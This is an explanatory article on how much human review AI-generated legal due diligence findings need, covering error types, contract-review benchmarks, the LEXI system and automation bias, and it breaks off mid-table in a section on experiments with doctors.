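# How much human review of AI output is enough in legal due diligence

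## What legal due diligence is and where AI enters it

Legal due diligence is the investigation of a company's legal position before a transaction, usually by lawyers acting for a buyer, an investor or a lender. Whoever buys the shares of the company under investigation (the "target") also takes on its debts, lawsuits and contractual obligations, and the target's own files are the main place to learn about them. Teams of junior lawyers used to read those files one by one. Now AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions about a document) do much of the first reading, and lawyers check the answers. A thorough check uses up much of the time the AI saved, but a quick one may miss an error that costs the client far more than that time was worth.

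### What the lawyers look for

*Due Diligence in Corporate Transactions* (Ciatto, Rubinstein and Suryavanshi, 2026), a treatise for practitioners, describes the usual sequence of legal due diligence. The buyer's lawyers send the seller a request list, and the seller responds by filling a data room, an online collection of documents open to the buyer's advisers. The lawyers log every request and open question in a tracker, and at the end they write a memorandum or report. Accountants and the buyer's own managers look into the target's finances and operations at the same time.

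According to Mondaq's *The Hidden Risks Of AI-Generated Due Diligence*, the data room for a young company's Series B financing, an early round of venture capital, holds perhaps 300 contracts, while one for a mid-sized acquisition can easily hold 1,500 documents: corporate records, intellectual property filings, employment agreements and commercial contracts.

The lawyers use this material to establish whether the target validly exists, who owns its shares, what it owes, to whom it has pledged its assets, whether it owns the software and patents it depends on, whether it holds the permits it needs, and who is suing it. They review customer and supplier contracts separately because the deal itself can trigger terms in some of them. A change-of-control clause gives the other party rights, often the right to terminate, when the company changes owner. If the clause requires a customer's consent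 and nobody asks for it, the target may be in breach of the contract once the deal closes. Loan agreements often contain a similar restriction to protect the lender, and executives' employment agreements may promise them a payment when the company changes owner.

The lawyers' findings shape the purchase agreement. According to Ciatto and colleagues, a deal seldom goes ahead on unchanged terms after due diligence. The buyer may ask for a lower price, for extra warranties (the seller's contractual statements about the company), for an indemnity against a particular loss, or for part of the price to stay in escrow with a third party until the risk has passed. Occasionally it abandons the deal. All of these remedies depend on finding the problem in time. For example, a buyer that finds a change-of-control clause before signing can insist that the seller obtain the customer's consent first, but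 it loses that chance if it only learns of the clause from the customer's termination letter.

### How much they read, and who relies on the result

Even before AI, lawyers did not read everything. Where a target has many customer and supplier agreements, Ciatto and colleagues write, lawyers typically review only the material ones, and where it uses one standard form with many customers, they identify the form and read a representative sample. The materiality threshold is the limit, often a sum of money, below which a contract or problem is too small to matter to the deal. A buyer might tell its lawyers to ignore any contract worth less than £100,000 a year. Such limits apply at two stages. Bloomberg Law's *M&A Due Diligence Checklist* suggests narrowing an over-broad document request by a time period or a materiality standard, so some documents never reach the lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *M&A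 Due Diligence Issues Reporting Template* is for an issues report, which is designed to leave out much of what the lawyers read.

*The importance of due diligence in business transactions*, by the British law firm Wright Hassall, distinguishes three depths of report. A general report gives a full picture of the business, including routine matters. A "red flag only" report covers only potential problems, most of which the parties can fix or negotiate around. Change-of-control provisions in material contracts are a standard example. A "double red flag only" report covers only the most serious risks: possible dealbreakers, issues above a value tied to the size of the deal, and risks that are difficult or impossible to cure.

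If a shorter report, such as a red-flag report, does not mention a contract, the client cannot tell whether the lawyers found nothing in it, found something trivial, or never opened it. This uncertainty matters once a machine does the reading. Ciatto and colleagues recommend that every report summarise the scope of the review and record its limitations. This helps only to the extent that the lawyers know what went unread.

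The client is rarely the only reader of a due diligence report. A bank that finances the purchase may want to see it, though Thomson Reuters' *Mergers and acquisitions due diligence guide* notes that the bank often has to sign a non-reliance letter first. Insurers have a more direct stake, because many buyers take out warranty and indemnity insurance (in the United States, representations and warranties insurance), which pays if the seller's warranties turn out to be false. Lockton's *M&A Insurance Solutions*, a broker's guide, says insurers need the buyer's legal, financial and tax reports before they will write a policy, and Foley & Lardner (2024) adds that they use those reports to decide what to exclude from cover. Walker Morris' *Warranty and indemnity (W&I) insurance* points out that even the wording of a risk can change how the parties to the deal treat it. Mondaq's *Vendor Due Diligence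 Reports* describes another arrangement, customary in Europe and rare in the United States, in which the seller commissions the report and the winning bidder may rely on it as if it had ordered the work. If reviewers miss an AI's mistake, it can therefore affect a loan decision or an insurance exclusion made by people who never saw the data room.

### Where AI enters

*What Cross-Border M&A Teaches About the Limits of Legal AI*, a June 2026 Foley & Lardner article by a practising deal lawyer, divides due diligence into scoping (deciding what to examine), issue identification (reading and flagging) and remediation (deciding what the findings mean and what to do about them). AI is used mainly for issue identification, where a model does in an afternoon what used to take a team two weeks. The article questions how much this saves, because a loosely scoped review may return 500 findings, of which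 perhaps 50 bear on the deal, and somebody still has to sort them.

AI tools are now common, though the best-known figures come from companies with a commercial interest. PE Professional's *Would You Let AI Buy a Company?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 senior dealmakers in 27 countries, conducted by FT Longitude in March 2026 for the data-room provider Datasite. Half of them reported regular or fully embedded use of AI in due diligence, and only 4% reported none. The respondents included accountants and private equity investors as well as lawyers, so these figures do not measure legal work alone. Deloitte (2026) found that 90% of organisations in its survey use generative AI somewhere in mergers and acquisitions, and about 37% of them use it across several stages of a deal.

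In Mondaq's *How AI-Enabled Legal Teams Are Transforming M&A Due Diligence And Contract Review*, a lawyer describes a project for Axiom, which supplies lawyers together with AI tools. The lawyer used Legora to query hundreds of a target company's agreements, and sent answers back with refined instructions when they did not look right. Large firms are also building their own systems. Sugue (2026), in *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence*, reported in September that Ropes & Gray, an American firm, wants to produce issue-level reports in hours instead of days, under lawyer oversight. The firm has given no date for deployment.

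### One contract's path through LEXI

Commercial vendors seldom publish how their products work, but *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes the inner workings of LEXI, a system that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS is developing with the law firm GÖRG. LEXI is still in development and has had only small first tests, but its design is clear enough to follow a single document through it, here an imaginary 40-page supply agreement with a change-of-control clause on page 31.

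The agreement arrives as a file in the data room. Text recognition and layout analysis turn its pages into machine-readable text and record the position of every paragraph and table, so the software can later point to a place on the page.

The next step is classification. The seller's folders do not reliably show what a document is, and lawyers often have to open one to find out which specialist should read it. LEXI gives a language model the text and a list of 72 document types in 14 areas of law and business, each with a description written by a human. The model returns one or more labels in order of likelihood and tags the companies within the target group that the agreement concerns. A lawyer can then accept, edit or reject the proposed labels, which is the first of two points at which a lawyer approves the result. However, when the model returns a single clear label, the system can apply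 it directly, leaving the lawyer to focus on documents with several plausible labels. If that single label is wrong, the mistake could pass the first review without anyone looking at it.

That would do more harm than a misplaced file, because the document type determines what the model looks for. Each type has its own catalogue of "extractables", which are named items of information, such as the governing law, each with a description of what to find. The catalogue for supply agreements may include change of control, but the model won't look for it in our agreement if LEXI has filed the agreement under a type whose catalogue lacks that item.

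Assuming the label is right, LEXI cuts a long document into overlapping stretches of several pages, puts the questions to each stretch separately, and reconciles the answers with another model call. For every question it returns an answer, an explanation and verbatim snippets with page numbers. It marks the answer "exact" if the model copied it from the document, "inferred" if the model had to deduce or reformat something, and "not_found" if the information is absent. The developers instruct the model to return "not_found" rather than guess. The software then searches the document's text for each snippet and highlights those it finds. A missing highlight means the model may have made up the quotation.

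At the second approval point, a lawyer compares the answer with the highlighted passage, corrects it if necessary, adds a comment or recommendation, and marks the item as complete. Until then, the answer is only a proposal, and LEXI does not use it in the report. The lawyer also assigns a risk rating.

LEXI drafts tables for the report from the approved answers, comments and ratings, and exports them as an editable Word file. The drafting model may not alter the lawyer's ratings or recommendations. If the approved record has nothing on a topic, LEXI leaves it blank. Lawyers revise the draft before it goes to the client, but a reader can't tell from the blank alone whether the contracts didn't address the topic or the model missed a clause.

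### Two kinds of error, and four levels of review

Each statement that the AI makes about a document is a finding, including a statement that a clause is absent. An error of commission is a wrong statement in the output, such as an invented or misread clause. An error of omission is something relevant that the output leaves out, such as a clause. A mistaken "not_found" counts as an omission because the buyer doesn't get the clause. Mondaq's *The Hidden Risks Of AI-Generated Due Diligence* sketches a case with both kinds of error. The AI made up three change-of-control provisions from the language of neighbouring contracts and failed to report two real ones buried in side letters.

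In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a data room holds 1,000 contracts, and 50 of them contain a change-of-control clause. The AI flags 56 contracts as having the clause, and 45 of them do.

| | Clause present | No clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the contract | 45 | 11 | 56 |
| AI does not flag it | 5 | 939 | 944 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 11 wrong flags are errors of commission. The 5 missed clauses are errors of omission, and they are somewhere in the 944 contracts the AI did not flag.

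Recall is the share of the clauses present that the AI found, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 45 of 56, or about 80%. Neither number means much alone, since an AI that flagged all 1,000 contracts would have perfect recall but a precision of 5%. Accuracy, the share of contracts that the AI sorted correctly, is even more misleading. It is 98.4% in the example, but a program that never flagged anything would still reach 95%, because most contracts have no such clause. Recall also counts every clause equally, whether it is in the target's largest customer contract or a photocopier lease, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how much money is at stake in the five clauses the AI missed.

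Which of the 16 errors a lawyer can catch depends on which documents the lawyer opens. In a brief review, the lawyer checks whether the AI's table or report looks plausible but opens no source documents. The lawyer may question a flag that looks odd, but cannot tell a contract whose clause the AI missed from the 939 that really have none.

A source check means opening the passage behind each AI finding and confirming that it supports the finding. In the example, a careful lawyer who checked all 56 passages could remove all 11 wrong flags. This would raise precision to 100%, but recall would stay at 90% because the lawyer would only open passages the AI had flagged, not the clauses it missed.

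To find the clauses the AI missed, someone has to read contracts it didn't flag. A lawyer can read a sample of the 944 unflagged contracts to estimate how many clauses were missed. Only about one in 189 of them contains a clause, so a small sample may well turn up nothing. In a full re-review, a lawyer independently reads all 1,000 contracts, whatever the AI reported. It is the only one of the four in which a person reads every missed clause, and it takes about as much reading as the job did before AI.

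## What AI contract review gets wrong, and how often

Any review short of a full re-review depends on assumptions about how often the AI makes mistakes and whether reviewers can spot them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how far lawyers should rely on AI, argues that whether a mistake is visible depends on its type. Lawyers can check errors of commission against the record, while errors of omission leave no sign in the output. This is roughly right for contracts, but some failures happen before the model reads any clauses, and in others the model quotes the contract accurately but the quoted text doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

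### Files that go missing or get the wrong questions

If the seller uploads a distribution agreement but forgets the side letter containing its change-of-control clause, the AI can't find the clause, and its table of findings will still look complete. A reviewer could spot the omission only from evidence outside the table, such as a sentence in the agreement that mentions the side letter or an open item in the lawyers' request tracker.

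Unreadable files are easier to notice, provided the software reports them. LEXI, the Fraunhofer system, has a separate label for files it cannot open or read, so a lawyer can ask the seller for a better copy. A bad scan may be more dangerous than a locked file because the model still receives some text. If text recognition turns page 31 of a supply agreement into gibberish, the model may return "not_found" for a clause on that page, just as it would if the contract had no such clause.

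A readable file can still be assigned the wrong document type, and the software then sends the model the wrong list of questions, as could happen with the supply agreement in the first section. Anyone can see the wrong label, but the table has no row for a question that the software didn't send.

Hübers and colleagues tested how well AI identifies document types, using two data rooms from real German acquisitions, one with 76 documents and one with 73. Each document had a reference list of one or more correct types, ranked by relevance, and the test counted how often the model's first choice matched the top type on the list. GPT-5.4, with its "thinking" mode on (the model works through intermediate steps before it answers), matched it for 98.1% of the documents in one data room and 95.2% in the other, averaged over two runs.

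Those are good results, but in the second data room the model's first choice was still wrong for about 5% of documents, and for about 4% the correct type was not among its first three suggestions. A lawyer choosing from those suggestions therefore could not have corrected most of the errors. If the 5% held in a data room of 1,500 documents, about 70 would start out under the wrong type. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, because a document can have more than one valid type. The projection is also uncertain because it is based on only 73 documents.

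### Missed clauses and invented ones

When the system misses a clause, the table shows only a blank or "not_found", and LEXI's developers have barely begun to measure how often this happens. A human expert compared 41 answers about German documents, from GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, with reference answers, and all 41 matched. The expert did not compare the source passages, so a correct answer could have come with the wrong quotation. Hübers and colleagues call the sample too small for a robust estimate of accuracy.

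Larger tests mostly use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a 2021 collection of 510 commercial contracts from American securities filings. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked the passages that belong to each of 41 clause types. One of these types, change of control, covers termination rights and consent or notice requirements.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran 19 models on CUAD's 102 test contracts. It told each model to answer "no related clause" if it found nothing, then counted how often each gave that answer wrongly. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.1% for GPT-4.1, but passed 30% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model that a firm could run on its own computers. Another small model, Gemma 3 4B, never gave that answer wrongly, but it had one of the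 worst overall scores in the study, presumably because it nearly always returned something.

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake on all 510 contracts, running each of four models three times. None of the four is among today's strongest models, but the pattern is still informative.

| Model | Share of present clauses it missed | Share of absent clauses it reported anyway | Accuracy |
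|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 89.0% |

The most accurate model in the table misses four times as many clauses as the least accurate, which misses the fewest. A law firm that chose a model on accuracy alone would accept those extra misses to avoid some false flags that a source check could have removed anyway.

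AI models sometimes find one relevant clause and miss others in the same contract. In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared four legal AI products with a group of lawyers. One task was to find any text related to disclaimers of warranties in a contract that contained three such clauses. Every product found at least one, but none found all three. In due diligence, a product could similarly find a change-of-control clause under "Termination" and miss another under "Assignment". The results table would show a correct finding and source, so a reviewer would have less reason to check the rest of the contract than if the cell were empty.

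A reviewer can catch an invented clause by checking the contract the AI cites. For example, the AI might report a termination right in a customer's 2021 contract but quote wording from the same customer's 2023 contract. Someone who reads only the table of findings will probably accept the quote, because the wording is genuine and sounds right, but anyone who opens the 2021 contract will see that the clause isn't there.

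The best-known figures on how often AI makes things up come from legal research, where lawyers ask it about statutes and court decisions. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a legal database and give the results to a language model, a method their vendors had advertised as eliminating, or nearly eliminating, made-up answers. The tools still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study defined a hallucination as an answer that contained false information or falsely claimed that a source supported it. The second part of that definition also covers cases where an AI attributes a clause to the wrong contract.

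Lawyers should not apply the 17–33% to due diligence, though, because Magesh and colleagues checked answers against the actual law. They note that a study of contract analysis would need to check answers against the documents the model received. The figures are also old. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all four scored higher than the lawyers. The study did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so it doesn't show how much their tools have improved.

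### Accurate quotations that mislead

Checking an AI's quotations against the contract doesn't catch every error. Suppose a clause on page 31 lets the customer terminate on a "Change of Control", which page 3 defines as a sale to one of the customer's competitors. The buyer isn't a competitor, so the clause doesn't affect this deal. If the AI misses the definition but quotes the clause correctly, a reviewer who opens page 31 will find the quoted words there, and only the capital letters will suggest that the term is defined elsewhere. The Mondaq article on hidden risks gives a similar example, in which a licence appears to assign intellectual property broadly, but a definition three cross-references away limits the assignment to improvements made in the first contract year. The article says AI tools rarely trace such definitions, but this is a practitioner's observation and isn't based on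 measurements.

Two sets of tests come close to measuring how well models follow a contract's definitions. For *ContractScrub*, a benchmark presented in 2026, experienced lawyers wrote contracts with deliberate mistakes, such as misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. Only one of the models asked to find them had an average recall above 0.60 across the error categories. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) used AI to plant ten types of contradiction in contracts, had experts check them, and found systematic weaknesses in the models' legal reasoning. Both tests are closer to proofreading a draft than to due diligence, where the contracts are already in force and the definitions are usually used correctly. But a model that overlooks a misused definition when its only task is to find such mistakes probably won't follow definitions reliably when it has dozens of other questions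 to answer.

Models also omit qualifications from clauses. A supplier's liability may be capped at $5 million "except for breach of confidentiality", and the AI may report only the $5 million. Yadav and Gurugubelli found faults in the content of 51% to 57% of the clauses that the models had correctly detected. The share was 65% to 74% for amounts and obligations, and 29% to 35% for dates and periods.

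Those startling totals probably overstate the problem for a deal team. Another AI model marked the output under strict rules that counted any omitted exception as an error, and most of the faults concerned the scope of a clause. Some may come from a disagreement with CUAD's annotators about where the relevant passage starts and ends. The marking is less likely to explain the gap between clause types, since the same model applied the same rules to all of them. A lawyer checking the source can catch an omitted exception by reading past the highlighted words, but will miss it if they only confirm that "$5 million" is on the page.

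Amendments are worse because the evidence is in a different file. A 2019 master agreement may require the customer's consent to a change of control, and a 2022 amendment may delete that requirement. An AI that reads each file separately will report the 2019 clause, and a reviewer who checks that file will confirm it. An amendment can also add a consent requirement to a contract that the reviewer has already marked as clean. LEXI cannot yet match amendments to the agreements they change, but Hübers and colleagues plan to add this, along with the detection of duplicates and different versions of a document.

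*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether one AI can catch another relying on a replaced clause. In part of the experiment, the AI reviewer also received a status line that wrongly listed the old clause as still in force. One model, Qwen2.5 14B, caught 41% of the faults without any status information and only 7% with the wrong line. A Gemma model's rate barely changed, from 32% to 31%. This comparison rests on nine clauses, fewer than the study's own minimum of ten, and is not presented there as proof. Still, neither a lawyer nor an AI who sees only the old clause can be expected to know about the new one.

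### Findings with the wrong weight

An AI can report every clause correctly and still misjudge which ones matter. It might rate a termination right as "low" risk because the wording is routine, even though the contract brings in 40% of the target's revenue, and rate an odd indemnity in an office-cleaning contract as "high". The reviewer can see both ratings in the table, but the facts that show they are wrong are usually elsewhere, in the revenue figures or the buyer's plans for the business. A brief review is more likely to catch this failure than any other, as long as the reviewer knows the deal. The Mondaq article describes a less obvious version, in which the AI flags fifty immaterial points and the three that matter are lost among them.

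Evidence on what AI contract review gets wrong comes from contract negotiation. Crosby, an AI-focused law firm, and the data company micro1 launched a negotiation benchmark in June 2026. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reports that the benchmark treats negotiation as a series of judgments about what matters, what to leave alone and how hard to push. Attorneys wrote reference responses for several rounds of bargaining over software service agreements and set the marking criteria. micro1 reports that GPT-5.5 came first by a narrow margin and that all the models had trouble prioritizing issues. In due diligence, the AI often has only the contract, without the client instructions a negotiator has, so there is little reason to expect it to prioritize better.

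LEXI avoids part of this problem by leaving the risk rating to a lawyer. But the lawyer can only rate the clauses on the list, so a missed clause gets no rating.

### How lawyers do on the same tasks

Lawyers miss things too, which affects how much a full re-review is worth. In the February 2025 study by Vals AI, lawyers worked under fairly natural conditions. About eight law firms supplied the questions, documents, ideal answers and marking criteria. A legal services company, Cognia Law, then recruited independent lawyers with suitable skills and sent them the questions as ordinary client work. The lawyers had two weeks and did not know they were in a study. An AI model marked each required element of the lawyers' and the AI products' answers as a pass or a fail.

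One task was to answer 30 questions by extracting information from 29 documents. The lawyers scored 71.1%, and the four AI products scored between 64.0% and 75.1%, with Harvey the highest. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the lawyers and the better products did about equally well. The hardest question required 40 items from three credit agreements. The lawyers got 39.2% of them right, while Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel got 61.7% and Vecflow's Oliver got 11.7%.

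The lawyers did better than the AI products when the contract did not use the term in the question. When asked to find "most favored nation" clauses, which promise a customer terms at least as good as anyone else's, the lawyers found a sentence that gave a client access to staff "no less favorable" than other customers had. Only one of the four products found it.

The lawyers lost some marks for reasons other than oversight. When a question asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly answered yes but left out that the party in breach sometimes had time to fix it. All the AI products mentioned this. The answer key, which lawyers also wrote, required that detail, though a client might not have wanted it. If two competent lawyers read an ambiguous clause differently, a study like this marks one of them wrong. The 71.1% therefore reflects a mix of carelessness,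 brevity and honest disagreement, and we can't tell how much each contributed. CUAD has the same limitation, since a model loses marks for disagreeing with the annotators even where they were mistaken.

There are also reasons to be careful with the AI results. Vendors could withdraw from any task before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew from all the tasks in the report. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. The products have changed since then, but there is no reason to think that lawyers have become much better or worse at reading credit agreements.

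*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) found that language models were "on par" with junior lawyers and outsourced legal reviewers at spotting legal issues in contracts. It also calls the models superior for contract review, but that follows only if their speed and low cost are counted too. Matching a junior lawyer is a modest standard for a buyer who cares about one missed clause in one large contract, because firms never relied on a junior's first reading alone.

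A full re-review can still be useful, but it is less reliable than it sounds because a lawyer can read a page and miss a clause on it.

### Why an average does not predict performance on a particular deal

Take the imaginary data room from the first section, in which 50 of 1,000 contracts have a change-of-control clause, and suppose that GPT-5.2 makes errors there at the rates in the table above. It would miss about 6 of the 50 clauses. It would also report a clause in about 112 of the 950 contracts that have none, so only 44 of its 156 flags, or 28%, would be right. On CUAD the same error rates leave roughly three-quarters of the flags correct. The model hasn't become any worse. CUAD simply has a clause to find in about 30% of cases, against 5% in the data room, so there are proportionally fewer chances to invent one. (The rates are averages over 41 clause types, and the model may do better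 or worse on change of control.)

Performance also depends heavily on the type of clause. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 out of 1 at identifying the parties and the governing law, but close to zero on uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property. The low score on uncapped liability matters more because such a liability could change the price, whereas few deals depend on whether the AI can name the governing law.

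The benchmark has few examples of rare clauses, so it provides little evidence of how often AI gets them wrong. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) counts how many of the 102 test contracts contain each type of clause. Only nine of the 41 types have at least 30 contracts with the clause and 30 without. Just one test contract contains a source code escrow clause, which requires a supplier to deposit its program code with a third party. The older, smaller model that Tekin tested never reported this clause, so it raised no false alarms for it but had a recall of zero. The model's overall recall of 82.2% doesn't show either result.

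Accuracy also depends on the language and type of document. CUAD, ContractNLI and MAUD, three of the standard datasets, consist of individual English contracts, and Hübers and colleagues warn that results on them may not carry over to German documents or to a mixed data room. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports on a Japanese-language test of an open model with extra training on contracts. The test gave the model one clause at a time, asked for the risks to the client and possible changes, and compared the answers with a checklist based on official commentary. On 93 clauses, the model covered 24% of the checklist. When drafting whole contracts from a list of terms, it scored 83%. The 24% isn't comparable with the CUAD figures, because this review task is harder than finding a clause, but a firm that judged the model by its drafting would badly overestimate how well it reviews contracts.

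Specialised contracts may cause similar trouble in English. Lawyers from McDermott Will & Schulte argue in *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that tools trained on standard agreements will miss subtle risks in niche provisions. They offer no data, but the near-zero scores on rare clauses are consistent with their argument.

An older type of model trained for a specific task can be more accurate than a newer model that wasn't. The ContractNLI dataset tests whether a model can tell if a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested ten recent open models on this task without giving them any examples. The best reached 81.2% accuracy, 5.7 points below a much older type of model trained on the dataset's own examples.

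The strongest general models do not do especially well on contracts either. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model built by Thomson Reuters, compares ten large models. They score from 68% to 77% on contract understanding and from 86% to 99% in mathematics. Kimi K3 ranks first on contracts but last, by a wide margin, on answering real users' questions, so the ranking also depends on the task.

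Vendors also choose the tasks in their own benchmarks. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers 11 AI systems, 3,282 head-to-head reviews and 21 guidelines, and claims that general-purpose AI fails on the provisions that matter most. LegalOn sells contract review software, so it had an interest in which guidelines the benchmark used, though the benchmark may well be sound.

Even an accuracy figure for the right product and documents may come from a different configuration than the one a law firm uses. GPT-5.4 ranked the correct document type first for 98.1% of the files in LEXI's first data room with thinking on and 84.2% with thinking off. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest and presumably cheapest version in the test, reached 66.5% with thinking off.

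## What a brief human review catches and misses

In a brief review, a lawyer reads the AI's table or report without opening the contracts. A law firm might defend this by arguing that the AI is usually right, so checking every source would mostly confirm correct answers. It might add that an experienced lawyer can tell from the table when something looks wrong and open those few contracts, and that the time saved is better spent working out what the findings mean for the deal.

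The AI's flags are much less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests. In the example from the first section, where 50 of 1,000 contracts have a change-of-control clause, the AI sorts 984 contracts correctly. But 11 of its 56 flags are wrong, while only 5 of the 944 contracts it leaves unflagged have the clause. A lawyer who hears that the tool is "98% accurate" will therefore trust its flags too much.

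The argument depends mostly on the second claim, that a lawyer can spot the errors from the table. For this to work, an error has to leave some trace in the table, and the reviewer has to notice it.

### Errors that leave no trace in the table

In *From Process to Evidence*, James Bryan Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that reviewing an output is not enough "even in principle" if it may have left something out. An omission leaves no sign in the text, so the only way to find it is to redo the tool's work. Williams is writing about court filings, where a brief that overlooks a controlling decision still looks complete to its reader.

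The argument applies to the five missed clauses in our example. They appear in the table as five blanks among 944, and reading it more slowly wouldn't help because the table doesn't contain the missing information. The 11 false flags give the reviewer quoted text to check. If the AI reports a change-of-control clause but quotes a sentence about subletting an office, a lawyer can see the mismatch without opening the contract. But if it quotes a real change-of-control clause from another contract with the same customer, the row looks correct.

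Suppose the lawyer spots four of the 11 false flags and deletes them. Precision rises from 80% to about 87%, while recall stays at 90%. If the lawyer also deletes two correct flags because they look odd, the final report contains only 43 of the 50 clauses, two fewer than the AI found, and recall falls to 86%.

Williams's conclusion that someone must redo the work is too strong for due diligence, though. A data room is a fixed set of documents, each of which either has the clause or doesn't, whereas there is no fixed list of everything a legal brief could have cited. Williams draws a similar contrast with e-discovery, in which lawyers use software to search a fixed set of files for a lawsuit and can measure what it missed. A deal team can also estimate omissions by checking a sample of unflagged contracts, but that means opening them, which goes beyond a brief review.

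A better reply to Williams is that experienced lawyers know what contracts usually contain, so a missing clause can look wrong to them. If the table shows no change-of-control clause in a bank loan, a finance lawyer will probably want to see the loan agreement.

How much this helps depends on how common the clause is in that type of contract. Suppose 90% of bank loans have one and the AI makes errors at the rates in our example, missing 10% of the clauses and reporting one in about 1% of the contracts that have none. Out of 1,000 such loans, it would leave a blank for 90 that have the clause and about 99 that don't. Nearly half of the blanks would be wrong, so the lawyer should open every loan with a blank. In our data room as a whole, where only 5% of contracts have the clause, one blank in 189 is wrong, and the lawyer has no reason to open one ordinary supply contract rather than another.

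A reviewer who expects certain clauses in certain contracts may therefore notice when the AI misses one in a loan or in a chief executive's employment agreement. But they won't notice when it misses an unusual termination right in a mid-sized supply contract or a side letter, and unusual terms are a large part of what the buyer is paying its lawyers to find. Expectations also don't help when the error leaves no blank, because the AI found only one of two clauses in a contract or the software filed the loan under the wrong document type. A red-flag report usually leaves out the blanks altogether.

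### Why reviewers accept errors they could see

People often accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and in monitoring tasks, this bias has led people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. A lawyer who sees "not_found" in the table may stop looking for a clause they might have found when reading alone.

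Laziness only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes an older definition in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Someone who has seen 200 correct rows has learned that checking finds nothing, and it is hard to give row 201 the same attention. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three screens and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. Some of that drop is due to practice. The task also had only ten screens, and it is much harder to stay attentive through a table of findings for 1,000 contracts.

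Reviewers also tend to stay too close to the AI's answer because they see it first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A lawyer who reads "termination right, low risk" will tend to check whether "low" is defensible rather than work out the risk independently, which makes a wrong rating easier to accept. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which anchoring on an AI's suggestion grew stronger when people had little time, as deal lawyers often do.

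A polished draft might make all this worse, because confident, fluent prose sounds reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it found had not tested it directly. There is better evidence that an AI's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three AI systems 60 questions on Indian contract law and had each rate its confidence out of 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 on 6.7% of the questions, Perplexity on 15.0% and Meta AI on 31.7%. The systems were told to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings.

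In the experiments below that test whether reviewers catch wrong AI answers, participants could usually examine the underlying material, such as a scan or a table of figures. A lawyer doing a brief review sees only the AI's account of the contract. The experiments are therefore closer to a source check, and a brief review is unlikely to catch more errors with less evidence.

### Experiments with law students

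Several trials, mostly of students, have examined legal work done with AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results blind. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and other researchers then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025): OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and Vincent, which draws on legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students from two American universities each did six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint, with two tasks for each tool and two without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, according to the abstract quoted in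 Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025). Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* (June 2026) reported that in a later trial with about 100 students, AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that students who used it early on understood the legal principles no worse afterwards.

These results support the claim that the AI is usually right, or at least usually helpful, but they provide little evidence about how well people check its work. The trials graded finished work, so a student who copied a good AI draft could score as well as one who found and fixed the mistakes in a bad one. To measure checking, a researcher would need the two rates Williams proposes, which are how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. He observes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often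 the tools fail but not how likely anyone is to notice.

No one has yet tested whether lawyers catch more errors in a table of findings when they open the sources than when they read only the table. Researchers could give one group of lawyers each task, using a table with known errors, and count what each group catches. Until someone does, the best evidence on whether professionals catch an AI's mistakes comes from medicine.

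### Experiments with doctors

In an experiment on torn knee ligaments, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed 200 MRI scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without, with two weeks in between. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The picture changes if we separate the readings in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong:

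| | Share of readings | Clinician right without AI | Clinician right with AI |
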